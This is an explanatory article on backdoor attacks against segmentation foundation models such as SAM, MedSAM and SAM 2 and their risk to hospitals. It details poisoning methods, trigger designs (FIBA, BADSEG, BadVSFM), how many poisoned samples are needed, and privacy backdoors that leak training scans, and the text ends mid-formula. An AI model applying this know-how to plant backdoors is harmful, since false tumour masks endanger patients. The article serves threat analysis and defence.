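# Backdoor attacks on foundation segmentation models and their risks for hospitals

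## What is a backdoored segmentation model, and how could one reach a hospital?

A foundation segmentation model is a large neural network that marks which pixels of an image belong to a given object. Its makers pretrain it on a large and varied set of images, and other people then adapt it to their own tasks, such as outlining a tumour on a scan. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in such a model. On ordinary images the model performs about as well as it should, but when an image contains a trigger, a signal the attacker chose in advance, the model produces the output the attacker wanted. Medical groups often start from weights (the numbers a network learns in training) that somebody else published, so they depend on strangers for part of the model's behaviour. The main danger is false outlines, but a related kind of tampering makes a model retain the private images a hospital later trains it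 on.

### Segmentation, SAM and MedSAM

One clinician may want the tumour outlined on a CT scan of a patient with liver cancer, while another may want the whole liver and the organs around it. *Segment anything in medical images* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to argue that a general-purpose medical model needs the user to indicate what to outline. This indication is called the prompt. The model returns a mask, a grid the size of the image that records whether each pixel belongs to the object. Masks from successive slices of the scan together give the tumour's volume, which doctors use to judge whether a cancer is growing or responding to treatment. Drawing masks by hand is slow. In a test by Ma and colleagues, two experienced radiologists spent 82% and 83% less time outlining adrenal tumours when they corrected the model's masks instead of drawing their own.

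The best-known model of this kind is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), from Meta. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, built it together with a dataset of 1.1 billion masks on 11 million photographs. It has three parts:

- The image encoder turns the image into internal features. It is the heavy part of the model, and it runs once per image.
- The prompt encoder turns the user's points, box or rough mask into numbers that the model can combine with those features.
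- The mask decoder combines the two and produces the mask. Together with the prompt encoder it takes about 50 milliseconds in a web browser, so a user can click, look at the result and click again.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RobustMedSAM*, write the whole model as one line, here with $x$ for the image and $p$ for the prompt:

$$\hat{m} = D(E(x), P(p))$$

$E$ is the image encoder, $P$ the prompt encoder, $D$ the mask decoder and $\hat{m}$ the predicted mask. This structure may make an attack harder, because a trigger in the image can influence the mask only through $E$, while the user's prompt enters separately through $P$ and steers the decoder towards the real object.

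SAM did poorly on many medical targets, especially those with weak boundaries or low contrast. Ma and colleagues therefore made MedSAM by fine-tuning SAM, which means training it further on new data. Their dataset held 1,570,263 pairs of a medical image and its mask, covering ten types of imaging and more than 30 types of cancer. They used 80% of it for training and the rest for tuning and validation. They updated all the weights in the image encoder (about 90 million) and the mask decoder (about 4 million), but left the prompt encoder unchanged because it could already handle the boxes that MedSAM uses as prompts. MedSAM ranked first on most of the 86 validation tasks, and SAM ranked last on almost all of them.

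### How close is a mask to the right one?

That ranking rests on the Dice score, one of two common measures of overlap. If $G$ is the correct mask and $S$ the predicted one, and $|G|$ is the number of pixels in $G$, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|G \cap S|}{|G| + |S|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. Both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical masks).

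Suppose a small tumour fills a square of 4 by 4 pixels, and the model predicts a square of the same size one pixel too far to the right. The two masks share 12 pixels and together cover 20, so Dice is 24/32 = 0.75 and IoU is 12/20 = 0.60. Dice is never lower than IoU for the same prediction, so a Dice from one paper and an IoU from another are not directly comparable.

Suppose the model instead predicts a square of 3 by 3 pixels inside the tumour. Dice is 18/25 = 0.72 and IoU is 9/16 = 0.56, both only slightly lower than for the shifted mask. But the shifted mask gives the tumour's area exactly, while the small mask understates it by 44%, which makes these very different errors for a doctor tracking tumour size.

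SAM also outputs an estimate of each mask's IoU. Mintun and colleagues designed this estimate to rank candidate masks for an ambiguous prompt. The same network predicts both the masks and the estimate, so the estimate is not an independent check on a network that someone may have tampered with.

### What counts as a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the problem for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. They considered users who outsource training or download a pretrained network, and built a street-sign classifier that identified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a special sticker on it. The network did well on the user's own validation images.

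For a promptable segmentation model the definition has two conditions. Let $f$ be an honest model, $\tilde{f}$ the tampered one, $T(x)$ the image $x$ with the trigger added, and $y^t$ the mask that the attacker wants. Then, for most images and prompts,

$$\tilde{f}(x, p) \approx f(x, p) \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{f}(T(x), p) \approx y^t$$

This definition adapts one from *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which leaves out the prompt. The target $y^t$ can depend on the image. For SAM, the paper considers three kinds of target: a mask with distorted boundaries, an empty mask where there is an object, and a spurious mask where there is nothing. In a hospital, these would correspond to a tumour of the wrong size or shape, a missed tumour and an invented one.

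The condition on clean images makes a backdoor hard to notice. A hospital that validates a model on its own scans measures clean performance, meaning accuracy on images without the trigger. Unless some scans happen to contain the trigger, the hospital learns nothing about how the model behaves on $T(x)$, no matter how large the test set is.

How well the triggered condition holds is the attack success rate (ASR), and here the literature is awkward, because each paper defines it differently. Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, count the share of the victim object's pixels that end up with the attacker's label. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, use two definitions. If the attacker wants an empty mask, they count the share of video frames in which the mask is completely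 empty. If the attacker wants some other shape, they take the average IoU between the prediction and that shape. (IoU is no use for an empty target, since the overlap with nothing is always zero.)

The choice of measure can greatly change an attack's score. If a backdoor erases 15 of the 16 tumour pixels in the example above, the attack scores 94% on that image by the pixel count of Lan and colleagues, but zero by the empty-mask count.

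### Two things that look like a backdoor

An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered, often invisibly, so that an untampered network gets it wrong. It exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that somebody put in the model. Researchers have also found universal perturbations, which are single patterns that mislead an untampered network on many different images. To a hospital, such a pattern would look much like a backdoor trigger. However, restoring a clean copy of the weights removes a backdoor but doesn't protect against adversarial examples.

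Ordinary error is a more common source of bad masks than tampering. Li and colleagues tested MedSAM, with no attacker involved, on medical images with simulated noise, blur and motion. Its overall Dice score was 0.801 with box prompts but 0.201 with point prompts, which had not been part of its training. A sudden collapse is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and a backdoor that caused failures only on certain patients could be mistaken for a known limitation. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical radiology model that misses early lung cancers in particular demographic groups, and nobody is alarmed because the misses resemble existing disparities in care.

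### From dataset to hospital

MedSAM shows how many groups can supply the data for a medical model. Ma and colleagues collected their images from public sources, including the Cancer Imaging Archive, the data-science site Kaggle and the competitions of a medical imaging society, and used the expert annotations that came with them. They removed incomplete images and inaccurate annotations, but this quality filter could well have missed a false mask that looked plausible.

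The attacker could also be whoever publishes the model. Meta released SAM under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and pass it on. This made MedSAM possible, but it also makes it easy to publish a doctored version. In their video study, Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads the result to a platform such as Hugging Face, where developers share weights. They argue that this is realistic because providers in sensitive fields often release weights without the training data, which leaves users little to audit.

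Other groups then adapt what they download. Some fine-tune the model itself. Others add small trainable modules and keep the main weights frozen, as *Slice-based YOLO-SAM hybrid prompting framework for automatic medical image segmentation* describes. *Generalist medical foundation model improves prostate cancer segmentation from multimodal MRI images* describes a prostate cancer tool based on SAM. Li and colleagues combined MedSAM's image encoder with the mask decoder of RobustSAM (a version of SAM for degraded photographs) and trained only the decoder. The finished model contains work by Meta, the makers of MedSAM and RobustSAM, and Li and colleagues. Nothing suggests that any of these files is tainted, but a tainted encoder would have gone into the new model unchanged.

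The last step runs from a device maker or software vendor to the hospital, and the evidence for it is thinner. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone poisons a commercial medical foundation model at the vendor, affecting 50 to 200 institutions at once. They call their scenarios projections, not documented incidents, and give this one medium confidence. They base it on studies from related fields and on the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which attackers inserted malicious code into a widely used software update. The mechanism seems sound insofar as a vendor that ships the same weights to many customers also ships any flaw in them, but the figure of 50 to 200 is better read as an illustration than as an estimate.

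### Who could do it, and what would they need?

The people along this chain have very different powers. The table combines the threat models in these papers with what someone in each role could ordinarily do.

| Attacker | What they can alter | What they can see afterwards | Must they place a trigger in a patient's image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor to a public dataset | Some of the training images and masks | The finished model, if its makers publish it; nothing inside the hospital | Yes, unless the trigger is something that certain scans already contain |
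| Model publisher, or someone who uploads a doctored copy | The training data, the training procedure and every weight | Nothing inside the hospital, unless the adapted model is published or open to outside queries | Yes, with the same exception |
| Adapter or device maker | The weights and the software around them | Whatever images, masks and logs the product sends back | Not by hand: the software can add the trigger |
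| Hospital employee who handles training data | The images and labels that pass through their hands | Patient images, and often the resulting masks | Yes, with the same exception; some staff have the access to do it |

Dataset contributors have the least control. Lan and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues in *Poisoning the Pixels*, assume an attacker who changes a small part of the training data but not the training process. Abtahi and colleagues describe a similar threat from hospital insiders, such as radiology technicians and research coordinators, who can slip false samples into data collection as part of their normal work but cannot change the model's code or the system that runs it.

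The need for a trigger is probably the largest practical obstacle. Zhang and colleagues, whose main concern is self-driving cars, point out that an attacker can easily print a patch and stick it up in the street. It is harder to get a trigger into a scan, because someone has to put an object in the scanner's field of view or change the image file before it reaches the model. A stranger who uploaded a doctored model two years earlier usually can't do either without an accomplice or a second break-in. A person who can already edit a patient's image file could also mislead the model without a backdoor, for example by painting over the tumour. The backdoor would mostly be more convenient, since one simple pattern works on every patient and leaves the visible anatomy alone.

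The exception in the table is more worrying. If the trigger is a property that some scans already have, such as the mark of a particular scanner or a trait of a patient group, nobody has to place it. The attacker can't choose individual victims, but the attack runs without further access. The lung cancer scenario of Abtahi and colleagues is an example.

A device maker, like anyone else who controls the software, can falsify the mask after the model produces it, without hiding anything in the weights. Attackers can also exploit flaws in the software that loads model files instead of planting a backdoor. Backdoors in the strict sense are most useful to people who can reach the data or the weights but not the running system, namely contributors, publishers and some insiders.

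### Wrong masks and leaked images

The attacks described so far violate integrity by making the model give a false answer. The other concern is confidentiality. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, sorts attackers by the property they want to violate. According to the OECD's summary, these properties are availability, integrity and privacy. An attack on availability, which stops the model from being useful, is the least stealthy of the three because staff would notice.

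An attack on confidentiality reverses the attacker's problem in the table above. In a privacy backdoor, the attacker tampers with a pretrained model so that it later reveals the images on which a hospital fine-tunes it. The hospital supplies those images itself, so nobody has to plant a trigger in a scan, but the attacker needs to get back either the fine-tuned weights or answers from the finished model. For a publisher who has no further contact with the hospital, that is as hard as placing a trigger. It is much easier if the hospital shares its adapted model with other researchers, or if a vendor does the fine-tuning and keeps a copy. Data exfiltration, the removal of private data from a protected environment without permission, also requires the attacker to get something back, and in that case the model file itself can carry the images out.

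## How does poisoned training data plant a backdoor in a segmentation model?

A contributor to a public dataset can plant a backdoor by altering only some of the training images and masks. The model learns the backdoor when a developer trains it on the altered data in the normal way. Most published experiments use photographs of streets. The attack also worked on kidney tumours in CT scans, though less reliably and with a much larger share of altered data.

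### One loss, two behaviours

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the predicted masks are from those in the dataset. Suppose the attacker takes a set of examples $D_t$, adds a trigger to each image and changes each mask to the one the attack calls for. The rest of the dataset, $D_c$, stays clean. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang and colleagues write the resulting loss as a sum:

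$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \mathcal{L}(\tilde{f}(x), y) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D_t} \mathcal{L}(\tilde{f}(T(x)), y^t)$$

Here $y$ is the correct mask, and $T(x)$ and $y^t$ are again the triggered image and the attacker's mask. The first sum trains the network to segment correctly, and the second trains it to produce the attacker's mask when the trigger is present. The second sum enters the loss without the developer writing it, because the training code adds up the loss over every example in the dataset, including the attacker's.

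One might expect the network to average the two lessons and produce slightly worse masks for everybody. A simplified calculation shows why it usually doesn't. Suppose the attacker has poisoned 5% of the images that show a tumour, and has relabelled the tumour pixels in them as background. With cross-entropy, a common loss, the penalty for each pixel is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the label in the mask. A network that ignores the trigger can't tell the poisoned images from the clean ones. Its best option is to give "background" a probability of 0.05 on every tumour pixel, for an average penalty of

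$$-0.05 \ln 0.05 - 0.95 \ln 0.95 \approx 0.20$$

A network that detects the trigger can match both the correct masks for clean images and the attacker's masks for poisoned ones, so its training loss can fall to nearly zero. The trigger, a patch that looks the same in every image, is much easier to recognise than a tumour. Clean images don't contain the patch, so the masks the network produces for them need hardly change.

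That last step is riskier for the attacker with medical images than with street scenes. *StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that endoscopy and ultrasound images often contain artefacts that resemble standard triggers, such as black edges, coloured patches and overlaid text. A backdoor with one of these triggers will misfire on ordinary patients' images, which lowers the model's performance on clean images and gives the hospital a chance to notice.

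### Relabelling a region instead of an image

To poison an image classifier, the attacker changes one label per image. To poison a segmentation model, the attacker edits part of a mask. Let $M$ be 1 on the pixels of the victim object and 0 elsewhere, and let $c_t$ be the label that the attacker wants there. The false mask is then

$$y^t = y(1 - M) + c_t M$$

Everything outside the victim object keeps its correct label. The network therefore has to learn a more specific rule than a classifier does. When the trigger is present, it must change the victim object's label and leave the other labels alone. The object's shape and position vary between images, and the trigger may be some distance away from it.

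In *ConSeg*, Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) give three reasons why planting a backdoor in a segmentation model is hard. The attack has to change a large number of pixels. Segmentation networks combine information from several scales, so a small patch has less influence on the result. The false label also often clashes with its surroundings, and a network that has learned how cars and roads normally fit together is unlikely to label a car-shaped region as road. To reduce this clash, their attack gives the victim object its false label but also relabels some of the object's pixels as things that commonly appear near the target class. They report a 15.55% improvement in attack success rate (ASR) over an earlier method that only swapped the labels.

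That earlier method dates from 2021. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes its success rates as low, though how low is unclear. Abbasi and colleagues report an ASR of 73.7% with a building as the trigger. Zhang and colleagues got 18% when they reimplemented what appears to be the same method with a black line as the trigger. ASR evidently depends on the particular combination of trigger, network and dataset, so one figure is little guide to how well a method works in general.

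If Abbasi and colleagues are right about context, some medical relabellings should be fairly easy to teach a model. A kidney tumour is surrounded by kidney, so a mask that labels the tumour as kidney fits well with the surrounding tissue.

### The Influencer Backdoor Attack

Lan and colleagues designed the trigger in their Influencer Backdoor Attack to work without touching the object it causes to be mislabeled, because someone who sticks a poster on a wall can't control where the cars will be. The trigger is a Hello Kitty picture on a wall, a pavement or the road, and it makes the network label every car pixel as road. This is possible because segmentation networks use a pixel's surroundings when they label it.

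Lan and colleagues tested three ways of preparing the poisoned images. The baseline puts the trigger at a random place on an object other than the victim. The second puts it as close as possible to the victim object, which makes the connection between them easier to learn. The third also places the trigger at random, but gives randomly chosen pixels elsewhere in the image wrong labels from classes that occur in the same picture. They argue that the network can reduce its loss on these pixels only by using more of the image, and that this makes it more sensitive to a distant trigger.

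The table shows their results for one network on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset with 2,975 training images. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of car pixels that the network labels as road. A network trained without poisoned data mislabels 0.13% of car pixels this way.

| Share of training images poisoned | Approximate number | Baseline | Trigger near the car | Random extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
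| 1% | 30 | 28% | 55% | 67% |
| 5% | 149 | 62% | 82% | 92% |
| 20% | 595 | 93% | 95% | 97% |

The network trained without poisoned data had a mean IoU of 73.6% on clean images, and these attacks lowered that by about one percentage point at most. A developer would ordinarily attribute a difference that small to chance.

At 1% poisoning, the second version's attack success rate fell from 55% when the trigger was within 60 pixels of the car to 9% when it was 120 to 150 pixels away. The version with random labels barely changed (67% to 65%). In a scan, the easiest place for a physical trigger is probably outside the body, some way from the organ of interest, so an attacker would need something like the version with random labels.

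Lan and colleagues also printed the trigger on a large sheet, placed it outdoors and analysed 265 video frames. In this test, the most realistic in their paper, the three versions had attack success rates of 60% to 64%, about a third lower than the best digital results.

### FIBA: a trigger spread through a CT scan

A cartoon cat would look odd in a CT scan, so *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) instead spreads a faint trigger over the whole image. It starts with the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks lie). The phases largely determine where edges and shapes appear. The amplitudes of the low-frequency waves, which vary slowly across the image, mostly affect its broad shading.

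The attacker picks an unrelated picture as the trigger and mixes its low-frequency amplitudes into those of the scan. If $A_x$ and $A_t$ are the amplitudes of the scan and the trigger picture, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the mixture, the new amplitudes are

$$A' = (1-\alpha)A_x + \alpha A_t \ \text{ at low frequencies}, \qquad A' = A_x \ \text{ elsewhere}$$

The attacker then combines $A'$ with the scan's original phases and converts the result back into an image. The anatomy stays in place, so the mask still lines up with it.

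For segmentation, Feng and colleagues used KiTS-19, a set of 210 CT cases with outlines of kidneys and kidney tumours. The backdoor was meant to make the network label tumour as kidney. They compared their trigger with three that other researchers had designed for classifiers. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of tumour pixels that the network labels as kidney. The figure after ± is the standard deviation.

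| Trigger | Tumour IoU, clean scans | Tumour IoU, triggered scans | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small white patch | 52.5% | 34.4% | 59.0% ± 18.1 |
| Faint overlay of another picture | 53.0% | 21.6% | 67.6% ± 6.4 |
| Slight warping of the image | 53.1% | 49.8% | 21.7% ± 10.2 |
| FIBA | 54.5% | 21.0% | 71.4% ± 4.9 |

The network trained without poisoned data had a tumour IoU of 56.2%, so FIBA lowered accuracy only slightly on clean scans. On triggered scans, the tumour IoU fell by more than half, but the kidney IoU fell only from 93.4% to 92.7%, so someone who glanced only at the kidney's outline would see nothing wrong.

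Feng and colleagues attribute the differences to the older triggers damaging the meaning of individual pixels. This fits the warping attack, which moves the anatomy so that it no longer matches the mask. The evidence is weaker for the faint overlay, whose ASR is only 3.8 points below FIBA's, less than either attack's standard deviation. FIBA's clearer advantage is that its images look more natural, but doubling the mixture strength to reach an ASR of 78% left visible abnormal shading on the scans.

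The 71% also overstates the backdoor's effect, because it includes ordinary errors. A clean network with a tumour IoU of 56% already makes many mistakes, and some of them must be tumour labelled as kidney. Feng and colleagues don't report how many. The warping attack gives a rough idea, since it scored an ASR of 22% while barely reducing the tumour IoU, which suggests that much of that 22% was ordinary error. If so, the backdoor itself accounts for perhaps 50 points of FIBA's score.

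The same method reached an ASR of 99.5% on a skin-lesion classifier with 10% of the images poisoned, whereas the kidney experiment used 30%. FIBA also requires an equal number of decoys, which are images mixed with other pictures but correctly labeled, so that only the attacker's chosen picture activates the backdoor. In the skin experiments, the decoys cut accidental activation by other pictures from 83% to 7%. Poisoned images and decoys together would have made up about 60% of the training examples in the kidney experiment, and a contributor to a large public dataset could hardly alter that many. Feng and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, such as an outside company to which a hospital entrusts its data for training. Their experiment shows that a medical segmentation network can learn a nearly invisible trigger, but it doesn't show that an outsider could plant one by contributing a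 few poisoned scans.

The network was also a conventional one trained for a single task, and there is little other work to compare it with. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers have rarely explored backdoors in medical segmentation.

### BADSEG: more kinds of false mask

The attacks above all make an object blend into its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is too narrow a view of the threat. Their framework, BADSEG (March 2026), covers four class-level attacks, which differ in whether the victim and the target are objects, such as cars, or background, such as road and sky. It also includes two attacks that are more selective. An instance-level attack changes only the object that carries the trigger, not others of the same class. A conditional attack needs both the trigger and some further property, which in their test was a red car.

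The attacker can still alter only the data, but prepares more carefully. BADSEG assumes that the attacker can collect similar images and train a surrogate, a stand-in for the network that the developer will later train. The surrogate helps with two decisions:

- The attacker searches for a trigger shape, size, position, number and transparency that together give a low loss on the attacker's masks. The best triggers were plain circles and triangles, and a more complicated logo worked no better.
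- The attacker picks a victim and a target class that the surrogate represents in similar ways. For each class, the method averages the surrogate's internal features over all pixels of that class to get a centre $\mu$. It then measures the distance $d(i,j) = \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert_2$ between the centres of classes $i$ and $j$. A short distance suggests that the network needs less poisoned data to confuse the two.

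The surrogate doesn't have to match the real network. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the class pairs with three architectures, the rankings correlated at 0.78 to nearly 1.

The main tests used BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes. The medical equivalents in the last column of the table are only analogies, since none of these tests used medical scans.

| Attack | Driving test | ASR | Medical analogy |
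|---|---|---|---|
| Object to object | Car becomes person | 0.91–0.94 | A malignant tumour outlined as a benign cyst |
| Object to background | Car becomes road | 0.91–0.94 | Lesion to background: a missed tumour |
| Background to object | Road becomes car | 0.96–0.98 | Background to lesion: an invented tumour |
| Background to background | Pavement becomes road | 0.91–0.93 | One healthy tissue outlined as another |
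| Instance-level | One chosen car changes | 0.89–0.91 | One of several liver metastases disappears |
| Conditional | Only red cars with the trigger change | 0.90–0.99 | A tumour disappears only on triggered scans from one type of scanner |

The published scores for the conditional attack don't show how often cars of other colours set off the backdoor when they carried the trigger, so it is hard to know how selective the attack is.

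Zhang and colleagues say that their attacks largely preserve performance on clean images. This holds for one of the three networks, ConvNeXt-T, whose mean IoU was 0.63 without poisoning and stayed between 0.626 and 0.631 with it. The claim fits PSPNet less well, since its mean IoU fell from 0.59 to between 0.49 and 0.51 in three of the four class-level attacks. A developer with an unpoisoned model for comparison might well investigate a drop of eight to ten points, but a hospital that receives only the finished model cannot make that comparison.

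### Where BADSEG fails

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on the choice of victim class. With road as the target, the ASR was 0.94 for cars, 0.75 for people, 0.41 for riders and 0.014 for trains, so the backdoor essentially failed to make trains disappear.

Zhang and colleagues give two explanations. Trains are rare in the dataset, so the network has few poisoned examples to learn from. They also find that the attack succeeds more often when the victim and target classes are similar, and riders and trains are very different from most other classes. Their other results favour the first explanation. When they kept cars as the victim and changed the target, the ASR stayed above 0.90 for all eleven background classes, even for sky, which has little in common with a car. Similarity seems to help a little, but a shortage of poisoned examples can make the attack fail.

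In medicine, the rarity of a tumour type could either hinder or help an attacker. A rare type may appear too seldom for a few poisoned scans to have any effect. But if one group supplies most of a dataset's examples of that tumour, someone in the group controls much of what the network learns about it. Many lesions also look much like the tissue around them, which would probably help the attacker.

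The trigger's position also affects how often the attack works. For the attack that turns cars into road, the attack success rate was 0.94 with the trigger at the centre of the car, 0.89 with it at a random place on the car and 0.70 with it somewhere off the car. The rate for the attack that turns cars into people fell much less, from 0.94 to 0.90. To erase a tumour with the most effective version of such an attack, somebody would have to find the tumour and put a mark on it, and getting any trigger into a scan is already difficult.

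Poisoned examples are easier to notice from their masks than from their images. Zhang and colleagues measured a close resemblance between their triggered images and the originals, but these scores don't cover the masks. The false masks are plainly wrong when compared with the picture, because they show only road where there is a car. A radiologist who reviewed a scan with an obvious tumour and an empty mask would probably object. The danger is greater when the false mask contains an error that people also make, such as drawing the boundary between tumour and organ in the wrong place.

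### How many poisoned images does it take?

BADSEG's headline scores match those Zhang and colleagues report for poisoning 20% of the training images. When they poisoned only 5%, the attack success rates were between 85% and 93%. They present this as an advance on earlier attacks, which they say typically needed 10% to 20% of the images to be poisoned, although Lan and colleagues had already reached a 92% success rate on Cityscapes by poisoning 5%.

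Medical researchers often poison 10% of the training data in their experiments, partly by convention. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, took that figure from earlier work and concluded that as little as 10% is enough, but they didn't test a lower rate. They studied classifiers, which decide whether a brain MRI slice shows a tumour or whether a skin lesion is malignant. In the MRI test, they raised the black background pixels from zero to one, a change nobody would see, and the trigger worked every time on three networks. They warn that normalisation, a routine rescaling of pixel values, can cancel this trigger. A backdoor that works in the laboratory may therefore fail in a hospital that prepares its images differently.

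One skin experiment planted a backdoor without altering any images. The researchers collected 335 photographs in which a doctor had left pen marks on the skin and labelled them all malignant, although 294 showed benign lesions. This made the pen mark the trigger. A contributor who can change only labels could do the same with any mark that already occurs in a dataset.

The difficulty of backdooring a large foundation model depends greatly on whether the attack needs a certain share of the training data to be poisoned or only a certain number of examples. MedSAM's training set had about 1.26 million pairs of images and masks. Poisoning five per cent of it would take 63,000 pairs, far more than one contributor could slip in unnoticed, though a few hundred would be easy.

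The best evidence on how much poisoned data a backdoor needs comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model with varying amounts of clean data, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

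There is some reason to expect the same of segmentation, because in the simplified calculation above, a network that detects the trigger has a lower loss than one that ignores it, however small the poisoned share is. Whether the network learns to detect the trigger then depends on the number of poisoned examples in training. But gibberish is a simple target that doesn't depend on the preceding text, whereas a segmentation backdoor has to find and relabel a different region in each image. Segmentation networks also usually train on the same images many times, so the number of poisoned images differs from the number of training steps that use them.

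The segmentation experiments can't settle whether the share or the number of poisoned images matters, because Lan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues changed the share within a dataset of fixed size, so both rose together. A test that separates them would hold the number of poisoned scans constant while adding clean ones. If the result of Souly and colleagues carried over unchanged, 250 poisoned pairs would be enough for a model the size of MedSAM, or about 0.02% of its training data. That is a guess, since they studied a different kind of network, but it is a good reason not to treat the 5% to 20% in the segmentation papers as a minimum.

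## Can a prompt-driven model such as SAM be backdoored?

Researchers have planted backdoors in SAM and in SAM 2, its successor for video, but the user's prompt makes this harder than with an ordinary segmentation network. In the most detailed study, poisoning the training data alone had almost no effect. The attack worked only when the attacker also controlled training, so it could come from someone who publishes a doctored model but not from someone who only contributes to a public dataset. Another group reports success with what appears to be poisoned data alone, so it is unclear how much protection the prompt gives. The evidence on medical images comes from a watermark that changes the model's confidence but not its masks.

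### BadSAM

SAM does poorly on unusual targets such as camouflaged animals, so users want customised versions. In *BadSAM*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who supplies a version that finds camouflaged objects well but contains a backdoor. They describe this attack as the first backdoor attack on a segmentation foundation model.

In the attack by Guan and colleagues, the attacker has a copy of SAM but not enough computing power to retrain all of it, so the attacker adds small trainable layers, called adapters, and trains only these and the mask decoder. Guan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images in CAMO, a dataset of camouflaged objects, by pasting a Hello Kitty-style icon into the lower right corner and replacing the correct mask with one that covers only the icon. The trained model should then outline the icon and ignore the hidden animal.

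On clean images, the backdoored model scored 0.83 for how closely the structure of its masks matched the correct ones, compared with 0.85 for the same design trained on clean data. On images with the icon, the backdoored model's masks matched the attacker's with a score of 0.92.

The 0.92 is weaker evidence than it looks. An icon in a fixed corner is much easier to outline than a camouflaged animal, and a network trained to pick out one object might sometimes outline a cartoon cat without any backdoor. Guan and colleagues don't report what the clean model does with the same images. They do report an average error per pixel of 0.01 on triggered images, but the icon fills only about 2% of the picture, so even an empty mask would have an error of about 0.02.

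Guan and colleagues published this work as a two-page student abstract, which does not mention point or box prompts from a user. It supports the idea that a customised SAM can contain a hidden backdoor, but it does not show whether a trigger can override a prompt that marks the real object.

### Why the standard attack failed on SAM 2

With SAM 2, the user marks an object in one frame of a video, and the model follows it through the rest. A memory bank stores features of the object from earlier frames. Developers have adapted SAM 2 to medicine by treating the slices of a scan like the frames of a video, so one prompt can be enough to segment a whole organ.

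In their video study (December 2025), Zhang and colleagues first tried a standard attack modelled on BadNets. They put a solid-coloured patch in the corner of 5% of the training frames and paired those frames with empty masks. They then tested the model on DAVIS, a collection of 150 short videos, with the patch in every frame. The attack success rate (ASR), here the share of frames with an empty mask, was 3.5% with point prompts and zero with box or mask prompts. Most of the 3.5% is ordinary error, since a model trained on clean data returned an empty mask on 2.1% of the frames. Three other triggers, including the one from FIBA, reached an ASR of at most 4%.

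To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which to adjust a network's weights so as to lower the loss on a particular image. For pairs of clean and triggered frames, they computed the gradients of the image encoder, $g_c$ and $g_t$, and compared their directions:

$$\cos(g_c, g_t) = \frac{g_c \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_c \rVert \, \lVert g_t \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. With the standard attack, the value was typically between 0.26 and 0.29, and it was negative for fewer than 5% of the pairs. So an adjustment that suited the clean frame usually suited the triggered frame too, and training did little to make the encoder treat them differently.

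Attention maps, which show the parts of an image that contribute most to the encoder's features, gave similar results. With the standard attack, the maps for clean and triggered frames were almost identical, highlighting the main object with no particular focus on the patch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prompt steers the model towards the real object in both kinds of frame, so the model never learns a separate response to the trigger.

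The attention maps support this better than the gradients do. A clean frame trains the model to mark the object, and a poisoned frame trains it to leave the same object unmarked. If the encoder represents both frames the same way, their gradients should be opposed, not aligned. Zhang and colleagues don't state which mask they used for the triggered gradients. If they used the correct mask, the alignment shows only that the encoder ignores the patch, which the low attack success rate already showed.

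The standard attack may also have failed because it needed more training or more poisoned frames. The model went through a small dataset only five times, starting from weights that already turned prompts into good masks. As in the simplified calculation for ordinary networks, a network that detects the trigger would still have a lower loss than one that ignores it, but training may have ended before the model learned to detect it. Zhang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for their own attack but not for the standard one, so their result is good evidence that SAM 2 resists a small amount of poisoned data and weaker evidence that it would resist more.

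### BadVSFM trains the encoder and decoder separately

SAM's structure also lets an attacker work around the prompt. The image encoder processes the picture before the prompt comes in, so an attacker who can train the encoder separately doesn't have to overcome the prompt's influence at that stage. BadVSFM, the attack that Zhang and colleagues designed for SAM 2, begins by training the encoder.

The attacker first fine-tunes an honest copy of the model on clean data, to use as a reference. Let $E$ and $D$ be its image encoder and mask decoder, and let $\tilde{E}$ and $\tilde{D}$ be the tampered versions. The attacker also picks a target image $x^*$. The first stage trains only the encoder, with the loss

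$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{x\ \text{triggered}} \lVert \tilde{E}(x) - E(x^*) \rVert^2 + \operatorname*{mean}_{x\ \text{clean}} \lVert \tilde{E}(x) - E(x) \rVert^2$$

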